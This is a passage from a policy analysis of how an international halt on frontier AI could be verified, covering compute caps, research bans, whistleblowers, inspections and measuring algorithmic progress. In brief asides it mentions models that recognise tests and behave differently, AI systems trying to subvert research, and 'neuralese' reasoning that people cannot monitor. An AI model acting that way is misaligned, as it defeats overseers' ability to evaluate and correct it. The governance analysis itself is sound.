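Lifland and colleagues think American restraint alone could gain about a year. They put China's raw capability lag at four to eight months, but expect catching up to take longer if American companies stop providing better models to distil and new algorithms to copy. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack 2026) is also optimistic, because the United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China. An international agreement could provide years or even decades, but its auditors would have a harder job.

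Within one country, the government can choose the auditors and punish a company that lies to them. The United States and China would have to agree on auditors, and each would probably want more access than a domestic regulator needs. METR's report on Anthropic shows why that access could be contentious, since the company removed most of the key evidence before publication. An American regulator might accept such redactions if it could see the evidence in private. A rival government would have to either trust the conclusions without seeing the evidence or learn another country's trade secrets.

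Company accounts also can't reveal a secret state project that no company runs. An international version would still need inspectors to find and count chips, and the cap would apply only to the chips they found. Lifland and colleagues expect that, without enough preparation, both countries might have to switch off most of their chips until they could verify compliance with a less drastic limit.

Even if a company complies honestly, the end of the agreement could be dangerous, because the chips it moved to serving customers would still be there and a government could move them back. Raising research's share from 15 to 65 percent would immediately more than quadruple research compute, and the increase would be larger if the company had bought chips in the meantime. This risk is why Plan A gives each side the means to stop the other's chips, although a domestic scheme that lasts only a year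 needs this less.

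## Restricting AI research and checking compliance

A cap on research compute does little to stop research that needs few chips. About half of the innovations Barnett studied would have been possible on eight H100s, too few for inspectors to find reliably. The MIRI draft therefore restricts AI research as well as hardware.

### Why MIRI wants to restrict research

Scher and colleagues reason that AI improves through better algorithms and data as well as more compute, so limiting compute alone leaves the other routes open. They add that a coalition can't keep lowering its compute limits to make up for better software, and that chip limits alone might fail if AI progress jumped suddenly or a breakthrough came from outside deep learning. They conclude that a lasting halt has to stop AI research too, though they say they aren't excited about this and that restricting research is normally a bad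 idea.

The argument also requires that large improvements remain to be found. Scher and colleagues argue that much more efficient algorithms should be possible, because people learn from far less data than AI models do. That comparison is a good reason to think such algorithms exist, but a weaker reason to think researchers would find them soon.

An agreement lasting a year or two could probably do without research restrictions. In the earlier example, the owner of an exempt cluster of 16 H100s had to wait 2.6 years before training a dangerous model, even with software improving 10× a year. MIRI wants a halt that could last decades, which is longer than any realistic margin of this kind.

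### What the draft would ban, control and leave free

The draft restricts research that would materially advance AI towards superintelligence or make the agreement harder to verify. It names four kinds:

- training methods that make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to develop
- methods for training a model across scattered sites or evading the compute thresholds
- better ways to manufacture AI chips
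- more powerful or more efficient chip designs

A division of the coalition's technical body would classify each restricted activity as prohibited or controlled. Countries would have to stop prohibited research and couldn't fund, host, teach or publish it. Controlled research could continue under monitoring. Work on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis, drug discovery or climate modelling, would stay unrestricted as long as it didn't advance general AI abilities.

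Each country would also need an agency that keeps in touch with researchers in neighbouring fields, penalises violations and gives people a secure way to report a restricted discovery they made by accident.

The draft doesn't specify which restricted research would be merely controlled. Scher also leaves the boundary open in a June 2026 paper on verifying these restrictions. This makes it hard to judge how well any check would work, since inspectors need to know what they are looking for.

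### How much a ban might slow progress

Scher guesses that a ban would cut effort on frontier research to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level. The guess depends on credible enforcement, most people and companies obeying the law, investors withdrawing, and the work acquiring a stigma. No data on a comparable ban support it.

If software was improving 10× a year before the ban, the 400-fold gain that the exempt cluster needs would have taken 2.6 years. The table gives rough estimates of how long it would take after the ban, under two assumptions about how the number of doublings a year depends on research effort. A square-root relationship would suit a field in which extra researchers mostly duplicate each other's work.

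| Remaining effort | Progress proportional to effort | Progress proportional to the square root of effort |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 26 years | 8 years |
| 1% | 260 years | 26 years |

If the starting rate were 3× a year, each of these times would roughly double. The restrictions look valuable even in the least favourable case, where they more than triple the time available. But the calculation assumes that all research effort is equally productive. A ban would deter academics and companies much more than a state running a secret project, and that state could recruit some of the best researchers. If the remaining 10 percent of effort included them, progress might slow much less than calculated.

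### How many people could do the research

The MIRI draft assumes that inspectors could keep track of most of the people who matter. To estimate how many there are, Scher and colleagues added up the contributors credited on six leading models from different companies and got 2,708. They raised this to about 5,000 to allow for Anthropic, xAI and other developers that don't publish enough detail. The number grows quickly under wider definitions of who matters.

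| Group | Estimated size |
|---|---|
| People whom the head of an Amazon AI lab would trust to build a frontier model on a huge budget | Fewer than 150 |
| Technical staff of the leading AI companies | 5,000 |
| Attendees of the top AI conferences | 70,000 |
| Employees of the main AI hardware companies | 1 million |
| People with basic technical knowledge of AI | Millions to tens of millions |

Scher considers tens of thousands a reasonable overall figure. That seems right for an agreement that started soon, although lists of contributors are a crude measure of who can advance the frontier. The figure would be less reliable after a decade, because students could still learn the methods from published papers, which nobody can withdraw, even if they had no legal way to practise on large models.

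### Finding covert projects

Scher's paper lists 28 mechanisms for checking compliance, from a larger set that Scher considered.

| Target | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Covert projects | 8 | Whistleblowers, intelligence gathering, interviews, search warrants, sting operations |
| Declared organisations | 12 | Automated code review, resident auditors, review of papers before publication |
| Declared chips | 5 | Inspection of training methods and data, classifiers for inference |
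| Proliferation | 3 | Keeping research-capable models, algorithms and data from spreading |

Five of the 28 aren't verification in the usual sense. For example, world leaders could publicly order their officials to report any secret AI project, which would make violations less likely but wouldn't reveal one directly.

Whistleblowers are among the most promising sources because a covert project has to trust everyone who works on it. Scher cites the reward programme of the US Securities and Exchange Commission as a model. The Commission gives informants 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. A secret state project might never pay a penalty, so the coalition would probably have to fund the rewards itself.

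The MIRI draft would also offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families, and would void any contract that forbids staff to report a violation. One precedent for taking in people with sensitive knowledge dates from 1992, when the United States made up to 750 visas available to scientists from the former Soviet Union and the Baltic states with expertise in weapons or other high technology. Scher and colleagues warn that cash rewards for whistleblowers might look like paying citizens to betray their own country, which could make governments less willing to sign.

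The chance that someone reports a project depends heavily on how many people work on it. If each person independently had a 1 percent chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance of at least one report that year would be about 95 percent for a project with 300 people and 10 percent for one with ten. The real chances are probably lower, since a state would choose loyal staff and could threaten their families.

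Intelligence agencies could look for violations without waiting for someone to come forward, by intercepting communications, watching for unusual hiring or chip rentals, and recruiting informants. They could also search published research for signs of banned work, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) collects scientific literature to help detect undeclared nuclear activity. Arms control treaties from SALT I in 1972 to New START in 2010 explicitly allowed each side to monitor the other by its own technical means, such as satellites, and prohibited interference with that monitoring.

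These methods have exposed nuclear violations. Intelligence from member states helped the IAEA investigate Iran's undeclared uranium enrichment, and led it to demand a special inspection over undeclared plutonium production in North Korea. North Korea built nuclear weapons anyway, so detection helps only if other countries can act on it. Both cases involved large physical facilities. Intelligence agencies would have a good chance of noticing a state that hired hundreds of AI researchers and bought thousands of chips, but they could easily miss a small team in an existing military laboratory.

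Inspectors could interview people who used to do restricted research or who now work in a neighbouring field, and keep track of where they are employed. The Chemical Weapons Convention already gives inspectors the right to interview staff at the facilities they visit. The workload looks manageable. If each interviewer held 200 interviews a year, 50 interviewers could see 5,000 researchers twice a year, and 700 could do the same for all 70,000 conference attendees.

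An interview would be most useful when someone couldn't explain what they had been working on, or when a well-known researcher had disappeared. It would miss anyone who wasn't on the list, and some people lie well. The CIA and the National Security Agency require all their staff to take polygraph tests, but scientists haven't established that these are reliable for screening. The MIRI draft also lets a researcher's home country oversee the interview to prevent misconduct, so if that country were cheating, one of its officials would be in the room.

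If these sources pointed to a particular site, other countries could ask for a challenge inspection at short notice. Under the MIRI draft, the host country would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours of the council's request and would face at most 20 such inspections a year. But the council would have to approve each one by consensus, so the United States or China could block an inspection of its own facilities. This is a serious weakness, because these two countries have the most capacity to run a covert project.

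### Checking companies and their training runs

The MIRI draft would allow companies such as OpenAI to continue serving existing models, so they would still have skilled staff and many chips. Scher favours automated code review for these companies. An AI system would read all of a company's code, and perhaps its experiment logs and research documents, and report to inspectors only whether it had found signs of restricted research. This could protect trade secrets while covering far more material than human auditors could read.

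Software companies already use similar tools to find bugs and security flaws. Adapted to check compliance with an agreement, they could catch a team that drifted into restricted research, or one that did it on the company's own systems without trying hard to hide it. They would miss code on a private laptop or an undeclared server. Inspectors would also need proof that all code had been reviewed and that nobody had tricked or tampered with the reviewing system. A model that can recognise an original training method might also be able to invent one, so the reviewing system could itself need close control.

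Other measures could cover some of these gaps. Monitoring software on work devices could reveal code that staff haven't submitted, and secure workplaces could keep out personal devices. Human auditors could ask a team why it exists and check whether its explanation matches its work. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept resident inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. Scher also suggests having several employees from different divisions regularly sign statements that no restricted research is under way. This would be cheap, but Scher doesn't expect it to stop a highly competent violator.

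Inspecting training runs would make restricted research less useful to a covert project. A project might develop a new method on a small hidden cluster and then want to use it on a much larger one. Since most large clusters would be monitored, it would have to submit its code for inspection. If inspectors found a technique that wasn't on the approved list, they would stop the run and suspect that someone had broken the research rules.

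The closest parallel in arms control is probably the START I treaty of 1991. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to share almost all the data their missiles transmitted during test flights, which let each side check the missiles' performance against the treaty. Engineers need such data for their own tests, just as developers need working code to train a model.

This check should be quite effective against a company that has no hidden chips. It can't detect a method that a state develops and uses entirely on hidden chips, and the draft doesn't require anyone to report runs below 10^22 FLOP. Better training data would also be hard to recognise. Inspectors would have to confirm which data the developer used, and the methods for doing this aren't ready. They would also need a rule for deciding when an improvement in the data counts as restricted research.

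Scher is uncertain overall and gives reasons for both optimism and pessimism. Scher was blunter in an earlier talk, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (2025), calling verification of the research ban one of the weak points in MIRI's plan and describing the methods as a "kitchen sink approach".

### Ideas leave little to measure

Arms inspectors usually have something physical to measure. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes that trained experts can independently check the measurements used in arms control, but that there is no comparable way to detect harmful outcomes from AI in advance. Detectors can find nuclear material at a border because it is radioactive, but as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out, they can't find AI chips that way, and a new algorithm is even easier to carry.

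Scher replies that research still leaves traces. Researchers need to record their ideas and results, which gives investigators documents to find, and they need chips to test whether an idea works. This argument is persuasive for a project that has to try hundreds of ideas and test the best ones at scale, but much less so for one researcher with a good idea and a few chips.

The record of earlier weapons treaties also suggests that verification works best on declared facilities. Countries have declared 97 chemical weapons production facilities under the Chemical Weapons Convention, and inspectors have verified the destruction of most of them. The convention also allows challenge inspections of undeclared sites, which countries cannot refuse. This power is the part of the convention most relevant to covert AI projects, but Baker and colleagues report that no country has ever used it.

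Nuclear inspections are more extensive. The IAEA monitors more than 700 declared facilities and uses over 1,400 surveillance cameras. But the system took decades to build and still has significant gaps, and inspectors missed Iraq's secret nuclear programme for years.

Biological weapons are probably the closest comparison, because a small group can do dangerous work with equipment that also has ordinary uses. The Biological Weapons Convention has no formal verification system, and Baker and colleagues describe it as notoriously violated. An AI agreement would be easier to verify in one respect, because large training runs need specialised hardware that inspectors can count. This would help much less in detecting the early research.

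Secrecy has occasionally held back a rival even without inspections. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, describe how physicists outside Germany began withholding nuclear research in 1940. One unpublished result showed that graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists made their own measurements, got them wrong and turned to heavy water, but never obtained enough of it. However, most of the basic science was already public, as it is in AI today.

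### Where harmless research ends

A researcher may not know that a method is dangerous until others have built on it. The Transformer began as a method for machine translation, which a reviewer might well have classed as a specific application. Within a few years it was the basis of nearly all frontier AI. Rules that are too narrow will miss discoveries like this, but rules broad enough to catch them would also cover much harmless work, including some safety research.

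The MIRI draft deals with uncertain work mainly through a controlled category, which lets the work continue under supervision. Researchers could ask the technical body for a ruling before they started, and the body could change the boundary as the field developed. American officials make similar decisions about which nuclear information to keep secret. Scher also proposes that high-risk organisations register controlled research in advance and submit their results for review before publication.

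Advance registration would mainly prevent accidental violations. It would also make it harder for deliberate violators to claim ignorance, because inspectors could compare the work with the registered plan. But reviewers couldn't reliably predict what a line of research would lead to. Scher acknowledges that poorly designed restrictions could harm research they weren't meant to cover.

### Monitoring researchers

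Tools that detect illegal research could also help a government control its critics. Scher warns of political repression, excessive surveillance and the suppression of legitimate research. A list of researchers with their employers and contacts would be useful to any government that wanted to silence them, and rules against defection might restrict their travel.

Scher and colleagues reply that unrestricted development carries a greater risk of authoritarian rule, because a handful of people might control a superintelligence. They propose narrow legal powers, international oversight and transparency to limit abuse. The comparison will persuade people who think superintelligence is possible and near. Others would see a definite loss of freedom in return for protection against a speculative danger. The proposed safeguards would also be weakest in countries without independent courts.

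American law could also prevent the United States from complying with the agreement. Mark and Scher think classifying AI research would probably lead to a prior restraint, in which the government prohibits speech before publication. Courts presume such restraints are unconstitutional unless publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage. The government failed this test in 1971, when it tried to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War.

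The Atomic Energy Act offers a more favourable precedent. Under its "born secret" doctrine, information about the design of nuclear weapons is classified from the moment someone creates it, even outside government. In 1979 a court cited the danger of nuclear weapons when it barred the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on the hydrogen bomb. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published related material, so higher courts never ruled on the doctrine. The government also had direct evidence of what nuclear weapons could do, and Mark and Scher doubt that a speculative risk from AI would meet the same standard, however large it was.

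Mark and Scher expect fewer problems with a licensing system for AI models. Courts are more willing to accept licences if the rules are clear, decisions are prompt and applicants can appeal. Mark and Scher also think the First Amendment, which protects free speech, probably covers training algorithms, because people write and discuss them, but probably not a model's parameters. The United States might therefore find it easier to control the release of a model than the publication of the algorithm used to train it.

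Governments could begin with less coercive measures. In 2014 the United States paused government funding for some gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous. At the Asilomar conference in 1975, biologists agreed on voluntary limits for experiments that combine DNA from different organisms. Scher and colleagues suggest starting with limits on the funding and publication of AI research. This would reduce open research while restricting civil liberties less, but it would give a rival government little assurance about secret work.

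### Classified programmes

A government that wanted to break the agreement would probably hide its project inside a military or intelligence agency, where foreign inspectors are least welcome. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) compares this problem to the 1963 nuclear test ban talks. The Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. Inspections could help distinguish underground tests from earthquakes, but also created opportunities for spying. The two sides failed to agree on a complete ban, and the treaty they signed did not cover underground tests.

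Daley describes both numbers as political judgements about how much uncertainty a government could accept, not as the results of technical calculations. An AI agreement would involve a similar choice. Better analysis wouldn't necessarily make that choice easier, because an AI system that can find signs of banned research in a laboratory's records can also find other secrets in them.

Scher and colleagues propose less physical access and more automated checks at sensitive sites. Inspectors accepted limited access under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, when they stayed outside certain former missile factories and checked vehicles large enough to carry a missile. This worked because a missile is hard to hide. Inspectors at the gate of a research laboratory would learn very little, because staff could leave with a new algorithm in their heads.

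Whistleblowers and foreign spies can sometimes reach places that inspectors can't. Governments might also accept more intrusive inspections if they believed that superintelligence threatened everyone, including the country that built it. But a government could believe this and still want a secret project in case others cheated. The exemptions that make an agreement acceptable to armed forces would probably leave the largest gap in research verification.

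### When AI systems do the research

If models can do the research, the number of skilled people no longer limits the problem. By the earlier rough estimate, 16 H100s could run the equivalent of 12 full-time researchers, if a model could do the job and used 10 million tokens a day. At that rate, about 6,700 H100s could replace the 5,000 technical staff at leading AI companies. That is about 1 percent of Epoch AI's median estimate of the H100-equivalents smuggled into China through 2025. The project would need more chips for experiments, but it could run with far fewer people who might reveal it.

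Inspectors would then learn much less from interviews and employment records, and a list of known researchers would leave out most of those doing the work. They would have to rely on monitoring inference instead, which Scher expected in the 2025 talk to be much harder than tracking human experts.

Automation would make declared organisations easier to monitor in some ways. A company can log every instruction an AI agent receives and every program it runs, while much of a person's research happens in private thought and conversation. Mark and Scher also think American courts are unlikely to give AI systems speech rights of their own, so monitoring the systems should face fewer legal objections than monitoring people.

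The legal distinction is only partial, because the First Amendment probably protects text that a person creates with an AI system. A rule covering autonomous agents would therefore be easier to defend than one that let inspectors read a scientist's conversations with a chatbot.

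## Measuring algorithmic progress and capabilities directly

Limits on chips, inference and researchers restrict the inputs to software progress. A coalition could also measure the progress itself and revise its rules to match. It would then know how much more a permitted training run could achieve than when it set the limit, though measurement wouldn't reveal a covert project.

### A threshold in effective compute

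An ordinary threshold fixes C, the physical compute of a training run in FLOP. A coalition could instead fix the effective compute, E = A × C, so that the FLOP limit falls as software efficiency A rises:

FLOP limit = E / A

To measure A, inspectors would keep a standard training recipe from the base year, including the model design, training method and data. They would use it to train a series of models of increasing size, then train a second series with the best current recipe. If the old recipe needs 10^22 FLOP to reach a given test score and the new one needs 2 × 10^21, A is 5.

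Suppose the coalition starts with the MIRI draft's ban on runs above 10^24 FLOP and measures this fivefold gain a year later. Dividing each limit by five lowers the ban to 2 × 10^23 FLOP, the monitoring threshold from 10^22 to 2 × 10^21 FLOP, and the largest exempt cluster from 16 H100s to three. Software will keep improving, though, and if the pace holds and the next revision is a year away, by the end of that year a run at the new limit will have five times the intended effective compute. To prevent this, the coalition would have to lower the ban to 4 × 10^22 FLOP immediately.

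*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath et al., 2026) proposes a similar yearly measurement for AI companies, but notes that accurate figures could require training models a company has no other use for. The measurement also misses changes in the best achievable performance. For example, reaching 50 percent on a test might take less compute every year while the best score stays at 75 percent.

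The European Union's AI Act lets the European Commission amend its compute thresholds when algorithms or hardware become more efficient. The closest precedent for using effective compute itself is the Responsible Scaling Policy (Anthropic, 2023), a company safety framework that at one time required a full evaluation of a model after a fourfold increase in effective compute. In June 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was below that threshold, although it solved 64 percent of the problems on an internal coding test, compared with 38 percent for Claude 3 Opus. A model can evidently get much better at an important task without a large increase in measured effective compute.

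### How errors in the gain change the limit

Any error in A causes an error in the limit. The table starts with a limit of 10^24 FLOP and applies the yearly gains that Ho and colleagues derived from different LLaMA model families.

| Family used | Yearly gain (95 percent interval) | Limit after one year | Limit after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 | 4× (1× to 10×) | 2.5 × 10^23 | 6.3 × 10^22 |
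| LLaMA | 5× (2× to 10×) | 2 × 10^23 | 4 × 10^22 |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 20× (7× to 50×) | 5 × 10^22 | 2.5 × 10^21 |

The highest limit is five times the lowest after one year and 25 times the lowest after two. The intervals are even wider. With LLaMA 2, the limit after one year could be anywhere from 10^23 FLOP to the original 10^24 FLOP. A cautious coalition could assume the largest gain in the table, 50×, but it would then ban every run above 2 × 10^22 FLOP after one year, which would probably stop a lot of harmless work.

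Inspectors who trained their own models could do better than this. Ho and colleagues had to compare models of different sizes from different developers, whereas inspectors could compare two recipes at exactly the same score. But inspectors would want to measure the gain in small runs and apply it to large ones, which is harder. If a new method doubles efficiency at 10^21 FLOP and its advantage grows with scale as fast as the Transformer's did, by about 2.6× for every tenfold increase in compute, the gain at 10^24 FLOP would be about 35×. Inspectors who relied on the small test would lower a limit of 10^24 FLOP to 5 × 10^23, when it should be below 3 × 10^22.

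A coalition of governments could easily afford larger tests. According to MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*, a run of 10^24 FLOP costs around a million dollars. But testing a much better recipe at full size could create the model that the coalition wants to prevent. Stopping at 10^23 FLOP seems a sensible compromise, and would leave an uncertainty of about 2.6× if the new method behaved like the Transformer.

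Under the MIRI draft, the conversion would matter most when the agreement began. Monitored runs could use only algorithms that existed before the agreement, so A should stay close to 1 for declared projects once it was in force. But MIRI imagined the agreement taking effect after one or two years, and software would keep improving in the meantime. If it improved 10× a year, a run of 10^24 FLOP on the first day would be equivalent to a run of 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP using the algorithms available when MIRI chose that number. Negotiators would therefore need to measure algorithmic progress again before they signed.

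After that, the covert project's value of A matters most, and inspectors can't measure methods they haven't seen. They could only assume a rate of secret progress and lower the limits accordingly.

### Noticing that progress has sped up

A coalition that revises its limits once a year also needs to know when to revise them sooner. Ho and colleagues tested whether their combined capability scale could detect a sudden acceleration. They simulated benchmark scores in which capabilities began to improve twice as fast, then looked for a change in the trend among the best models. With moderate noise in the scores, the method detected the acceleration within two to three months if it affected all the models.

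That is fast enough to be useful, but the method raised false alarms in 38 percent of simulations with no acceleration. If acceleration occurred in one of every ten periods that inspectors examined, and the method detected every case, 100 periods would produce 10 correct alarms and about 34 false ones. An alarm would justify a closer look at the companies, but it would be a poor reason to halve every limit.

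On real data, the method found a bend in April 2024, after which the best models improved 1.95 times as fast as before. This was just short of Ho and colleagues' criterion of a twofold change. The result also depends on the data source. Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) note in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* that Anthropic's benchmarks showed its Mythos models on a new, steeper trend, while Epoch AI's independent benchmarks showed no recent speedup as of August 2026.

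### Gains that nobody can explain

If an agreement freezes both compute and methods, new models should stop getting better. Scher therefore suggests testing models for unexplained improvements. If a model does better than its declared training should allow, the developer may have used more compute than it reported or a method that the agreement forbids.

Inspectors could use the equation from Ho and colleagues to roughly estimate an efficiency gain from a model's score. Suppose a company declares a run with approved methods, and the model scores 0.3 units higher than earlier models of the same size. The implied efficiency gain is e^(0.3/k), where k is the capability gained per unit of log compute. This is 4.5× if k is 0.20, as in LLaMA 2, and 12× if k is 0.12, as in LLaMA 3.1. Either gain would be large enough to investigate.

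An unexpectedly high score could have an innocent explanation. Developers have long differed in how well they use their compute, so inspectors would need a separate baseline for each company. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies* lists techniques that improve a model without adding to its measured training compute, including distillation, synthetic training data, and reward models, which grade a model's answers during training. Better tools or more reasoning time could also raise a score without any new training.

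Researchers can't yet predict exactly what capabilities a given training run should produce. Scaling laws, which relate training compute to performance, mostly predict how accurately a model guesses the next piece of text, and it is hard to infer practical skills from this. The predictions also depend on algorithms and data staying the same. MIRI points out that both are changing now, but that predictions might become solid if a halt stopped progress in both. The test should therefore become more reliable the longer a freeze holds, and would be least reliable in the first year or two.

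Inspectors also need access to the model. An entirely secret project won't submit one, and a cheating company could submit a weakened version. Scher adds that current tests don't work reliably on models that recognise when they are being tested. Such a model might behave differently in the test than in normal use. Even without any deception, a test can't set an upper bound on a model's abilities, because a better prompt or further training might bring out some that the testers missed. A surprisingly high score is therefore fairly good evidence of progress, but a low score doesn't rule it out.

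Scher treats an unexplained gain as a reason to investigate further and thinks the method is most useful where inspectors have little other insight into AI development. That seems right, since governments that refused to let anyone read their companies' code might still let inspectors test a model before its release.

### Indicators of automated research

Efficiency and capability tests show that progress has happened. For earlier warning, a coalition could watch how much of the research AI systems are doing. Chan and colleagues propose 14 indicators, which include experiments, staff surveys, records of daily work and company accounts. The most relevant to a compute agreement are these:

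| Indicator | What it could show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| AI performance on research tasks | Whether models could automate the work | Tests leave out the messier parts of research |
| Researchers' time, recorded by software | A shift from writing code to directing and checking AI | Privacy; the software can't see people think |
| Division of compute | A shift towards internal inference | Companies need new systems to classify the work |
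| Compute as a share of research spending | Chips replacing staff | The share also rises if a company simply buys more chips |
| Number of researchers | Fewer people doing the same work | Hiring may rise until automation is nearly complete |
| Permissions given to AI systems | Which actions need no human approval | Companies first have to define and collect them |

Several of these indicators cost little to collect because companies already know how many researchers they employ and what they spend on chips. Chan and colleagues want companies to track the indicators and governments to set up confidential reporting, perhaps with only industry-wide totals made public. Governments would focus on the division of compute, the spending share, the use of AI in important decisions, and incidents in which an AI system tried to subvert research. Independent organisations could estimate headcounts and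 compute use from public sources and develop the surveys and time-tracking software.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends dashboards that combine such figures with standard measures, like the share of research engineering tasks that AI agents complete. Fist and colleagues ask companies to report their progress in units of effective compute, with separate figures for pre-training, post-training, algorithms, data, distillation and tools. These separate figures would help in revising a threshold, because they would distinguish improvements that a small project could copy from those that require more chips.

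Fist and colleagues would leave this disclosure voluntary and legally require only information about risk management. Voluntary disclosure may be enough to inform American policy, but a rival government would have little reason to believe the figures. An international agreement would need auditors to check the underlying records.

Nobody has settled how to act on the indicators. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) describes them as lagging signs of automation that don't establish when it has gone too far. One version of Anthropic's policy treated a 1,000-fold rise in effective training compute within a year as a dangerous acceleration, because this would be about two years of progress at the average rate from 2018 to 2024. A halt would need a much lower trigger, since an exempt cluster of 16 H100s needs only a 400-fold gain in software to match a run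 of 10^26 FLOP.

The AI Incident Reporting Act, a bill introduced in Congress in June 2026, would, according to Fist and colleagues, require a report when an internal model has shown, without prompting, that it can materially accelerate AI research. Such a rule needs no numerical threshold, but it leaves companies much room to decide what "materially" means.

### Publishing the research

Inspectors wouldn't have to infer software progress from scores and surveys if they could read about every new method. Under Plan A, nearly all frontier research would be public. The *AI 2040 transparency plan*, a supplement by the AI Futures Project, describes how this research could be published without giving away the models.

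Companies would do all their training and experiments in special research data centres, which American and Chinese auditors would monitor. One internal database would hold model parameters and other sensitive material, which no person could view directly. Another would hold code, prompts and the AI systems' written reasoning, and anyone could request information from it. Everything that left the site would also go into a public archive. Members of the public could buy compute at the site and run their own experiments on a half-trained model.

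To protect the parameters, the plan limits outgoing data to about one megabyte a second. This limit is weak by itself, since a thief using the whole connection could copy out a one-terabyte model in under 12 days. However, the thief would have to hide the model in traffic that anyone could inspect, which is considerably harder. A one-page description of an algorithm would take only a few thousandths of a second to send, and the plan includes no measure to prevent this.

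The main argument for openness is that it would improve regulation. Governments would have to decide which training methods are safe, and today the experts with the latest information mostly work for the companies the rules would restrict. If the evidence were public, rival companies and academics could find mistakes in it. A violator might also learn to evade a small, overworked team of auditors, but it would struggle to predict what thousands of outsiders might look for in the records.

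Publication would also weaken the incentive to race. The supplement gives the example of "neuralese", a form of AI reasoning that people can't read. A company might develop it now for fear that a competitor will do so first. If competitors could see and copy the result immediately, the company would gain little from giving up its ability to monitor the model.

The drawback is that covert projects could read the research too. The AI Futures Project estimates that about 67 percent of algorithmic progress would leak under full publication. If researchers worked at a secure site that released only redacted reports, an estimated 47 percent would still leak, because they would go home remembering what they had learned. The estimate falls to 14 percent if researchers have to stay on site and can't communicate with anyone outside. The supplement calls these figures very rough and invites security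 experts to make better ones.

### Steering progress towards compute

The AI Futures Project's main proposal is to reduce the number of new algorithms that could leak. It would slow algorithmic research and steer companies towards more compute and towards advances that are hard to copy.

To estimate roughly how much this could help, suppose that open companies raise their effective compute tenfold each year, either entirely through better software or through five times as much compute and software that is twice as efficient. Suppose also that the leaked share applies on a logarithmic scale, so that when 67 percent leaks, a tenfold improvement for open companies gives a covert project an improvement of 10^0.67, or about 4.7 times.

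| Transparency | Share that leaks | Covert project's yearly gain if software improves 10× | If software improves 2× |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full publication | 67% | 4.7× | 1.6× |
| Filtered reports | 47% | 3.0× | 1.4× |
| Researchers confined to the site | 14% | 1.4× | 1.1× |

Under these assumptions, slowing software progress to 2× a year protects almost as well as confining the researchers, even if companies publish everything. This is a strong point in the AI Futures Project's favour, provided that regulators can keep progress that slow and that it comes in small steps.

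In the AI Futures Project's scenario, however, companies and nonprofits around the world quickly notice a large breakthrough. A Chinese company gets promising results in 2031 with an AI system that keeps learning on the job, and after heated negotiations the United States and China agree to ban the technique. According to the scenario, the technique would still greatly help any covert project.

The critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* adds that the plan has no procedure for such decisions. The two presidents bargain and threaten until one gives in, while each country can disable the other's chips. One of the plan's creators replied that transparency would still be better than the current situation and that the team would welcome a better procedure. But a slow argument between governments is especially harmful when the details of the disputed method are already public.

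### Keeping algorithms secret

MIRI would rather keep new methods from spreading. In addition to the review of controlled research before publication, Scher suggests that AI companies secure the algorithms and data they already have. Other groups would then be limited to what the open-source community knew, perhaps several months behind the frontier. One US precedent is the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, which lets the government block publication of patent applications if disclosure could harm national security.

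Secrecy would also slow the research itself. Google published the Transformer in 2017, and companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic later built their models on it. If Google had not published it, other groups might have needed years to find something similar. But Scher expects secrecy to delay covert projects mainly at first. He also acknowledges that algorithms are hard to protect because they are often small pieces of knowledge. Secrecy also gives inspectors no continuing assurance that a hidden project has stopped making progress.

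If American and Chinese inspectors worked in each other's laboratories, both governments would learn of an efficient new algorithm even if nobody published it. These are the two governments most able to run a large covert project. Keeping the algorithm out of the public record would still stop smaller states and private groups from using it, which matters more as the chips it needs become easier to hide.

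The choice depends largely on whether development continues. If companies keep building more capable models, as under Plan A, outsiders need a lot of information to judge whether the next step is safe. During a halt, there are fewer such decisions, and each published improvement helps violators more because the legal frontier isn't advancing. MIRI's preference for secrecy therefore suits its own agreement better than it would suit Plan A.

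### Audits as a more limited option

Experience with company audits supports the case for openness. A staff member at METR, writing in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, describes the work behind the organisation's report on the risk of losing control of AI. METR had to justify each question in advance by its connection to that risk, so it couldn't just ask companies to describe their training in detail. Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers, and the companies could redact what they had shared. For months, only a small group within METR could discuss all the evidence. When more experts saw the cleared material, they raised many considerations that the small group had missed.

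With full publication, outsiders could ask new questions as they learned more and check compliance with a rule by looking at the work. The METR employee concedes that this would require companies to give up extremely valuable secrets and the United States to give up much of its lead over China. A more limited system of independent auditors is therefore more likely, and the employee is most hopeful about assessors who work inside the companies.

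Such assessors could also solve part of the measurement problem by training the standard models on the company's own chips with its latest methods, then publishing only the efficiency gain. A coalition would get the number it needs to revise a FLOP limit, and a covert project would learn the company's rate of improvement but not its methods. The assessors would need much broader access than METR had for its report.
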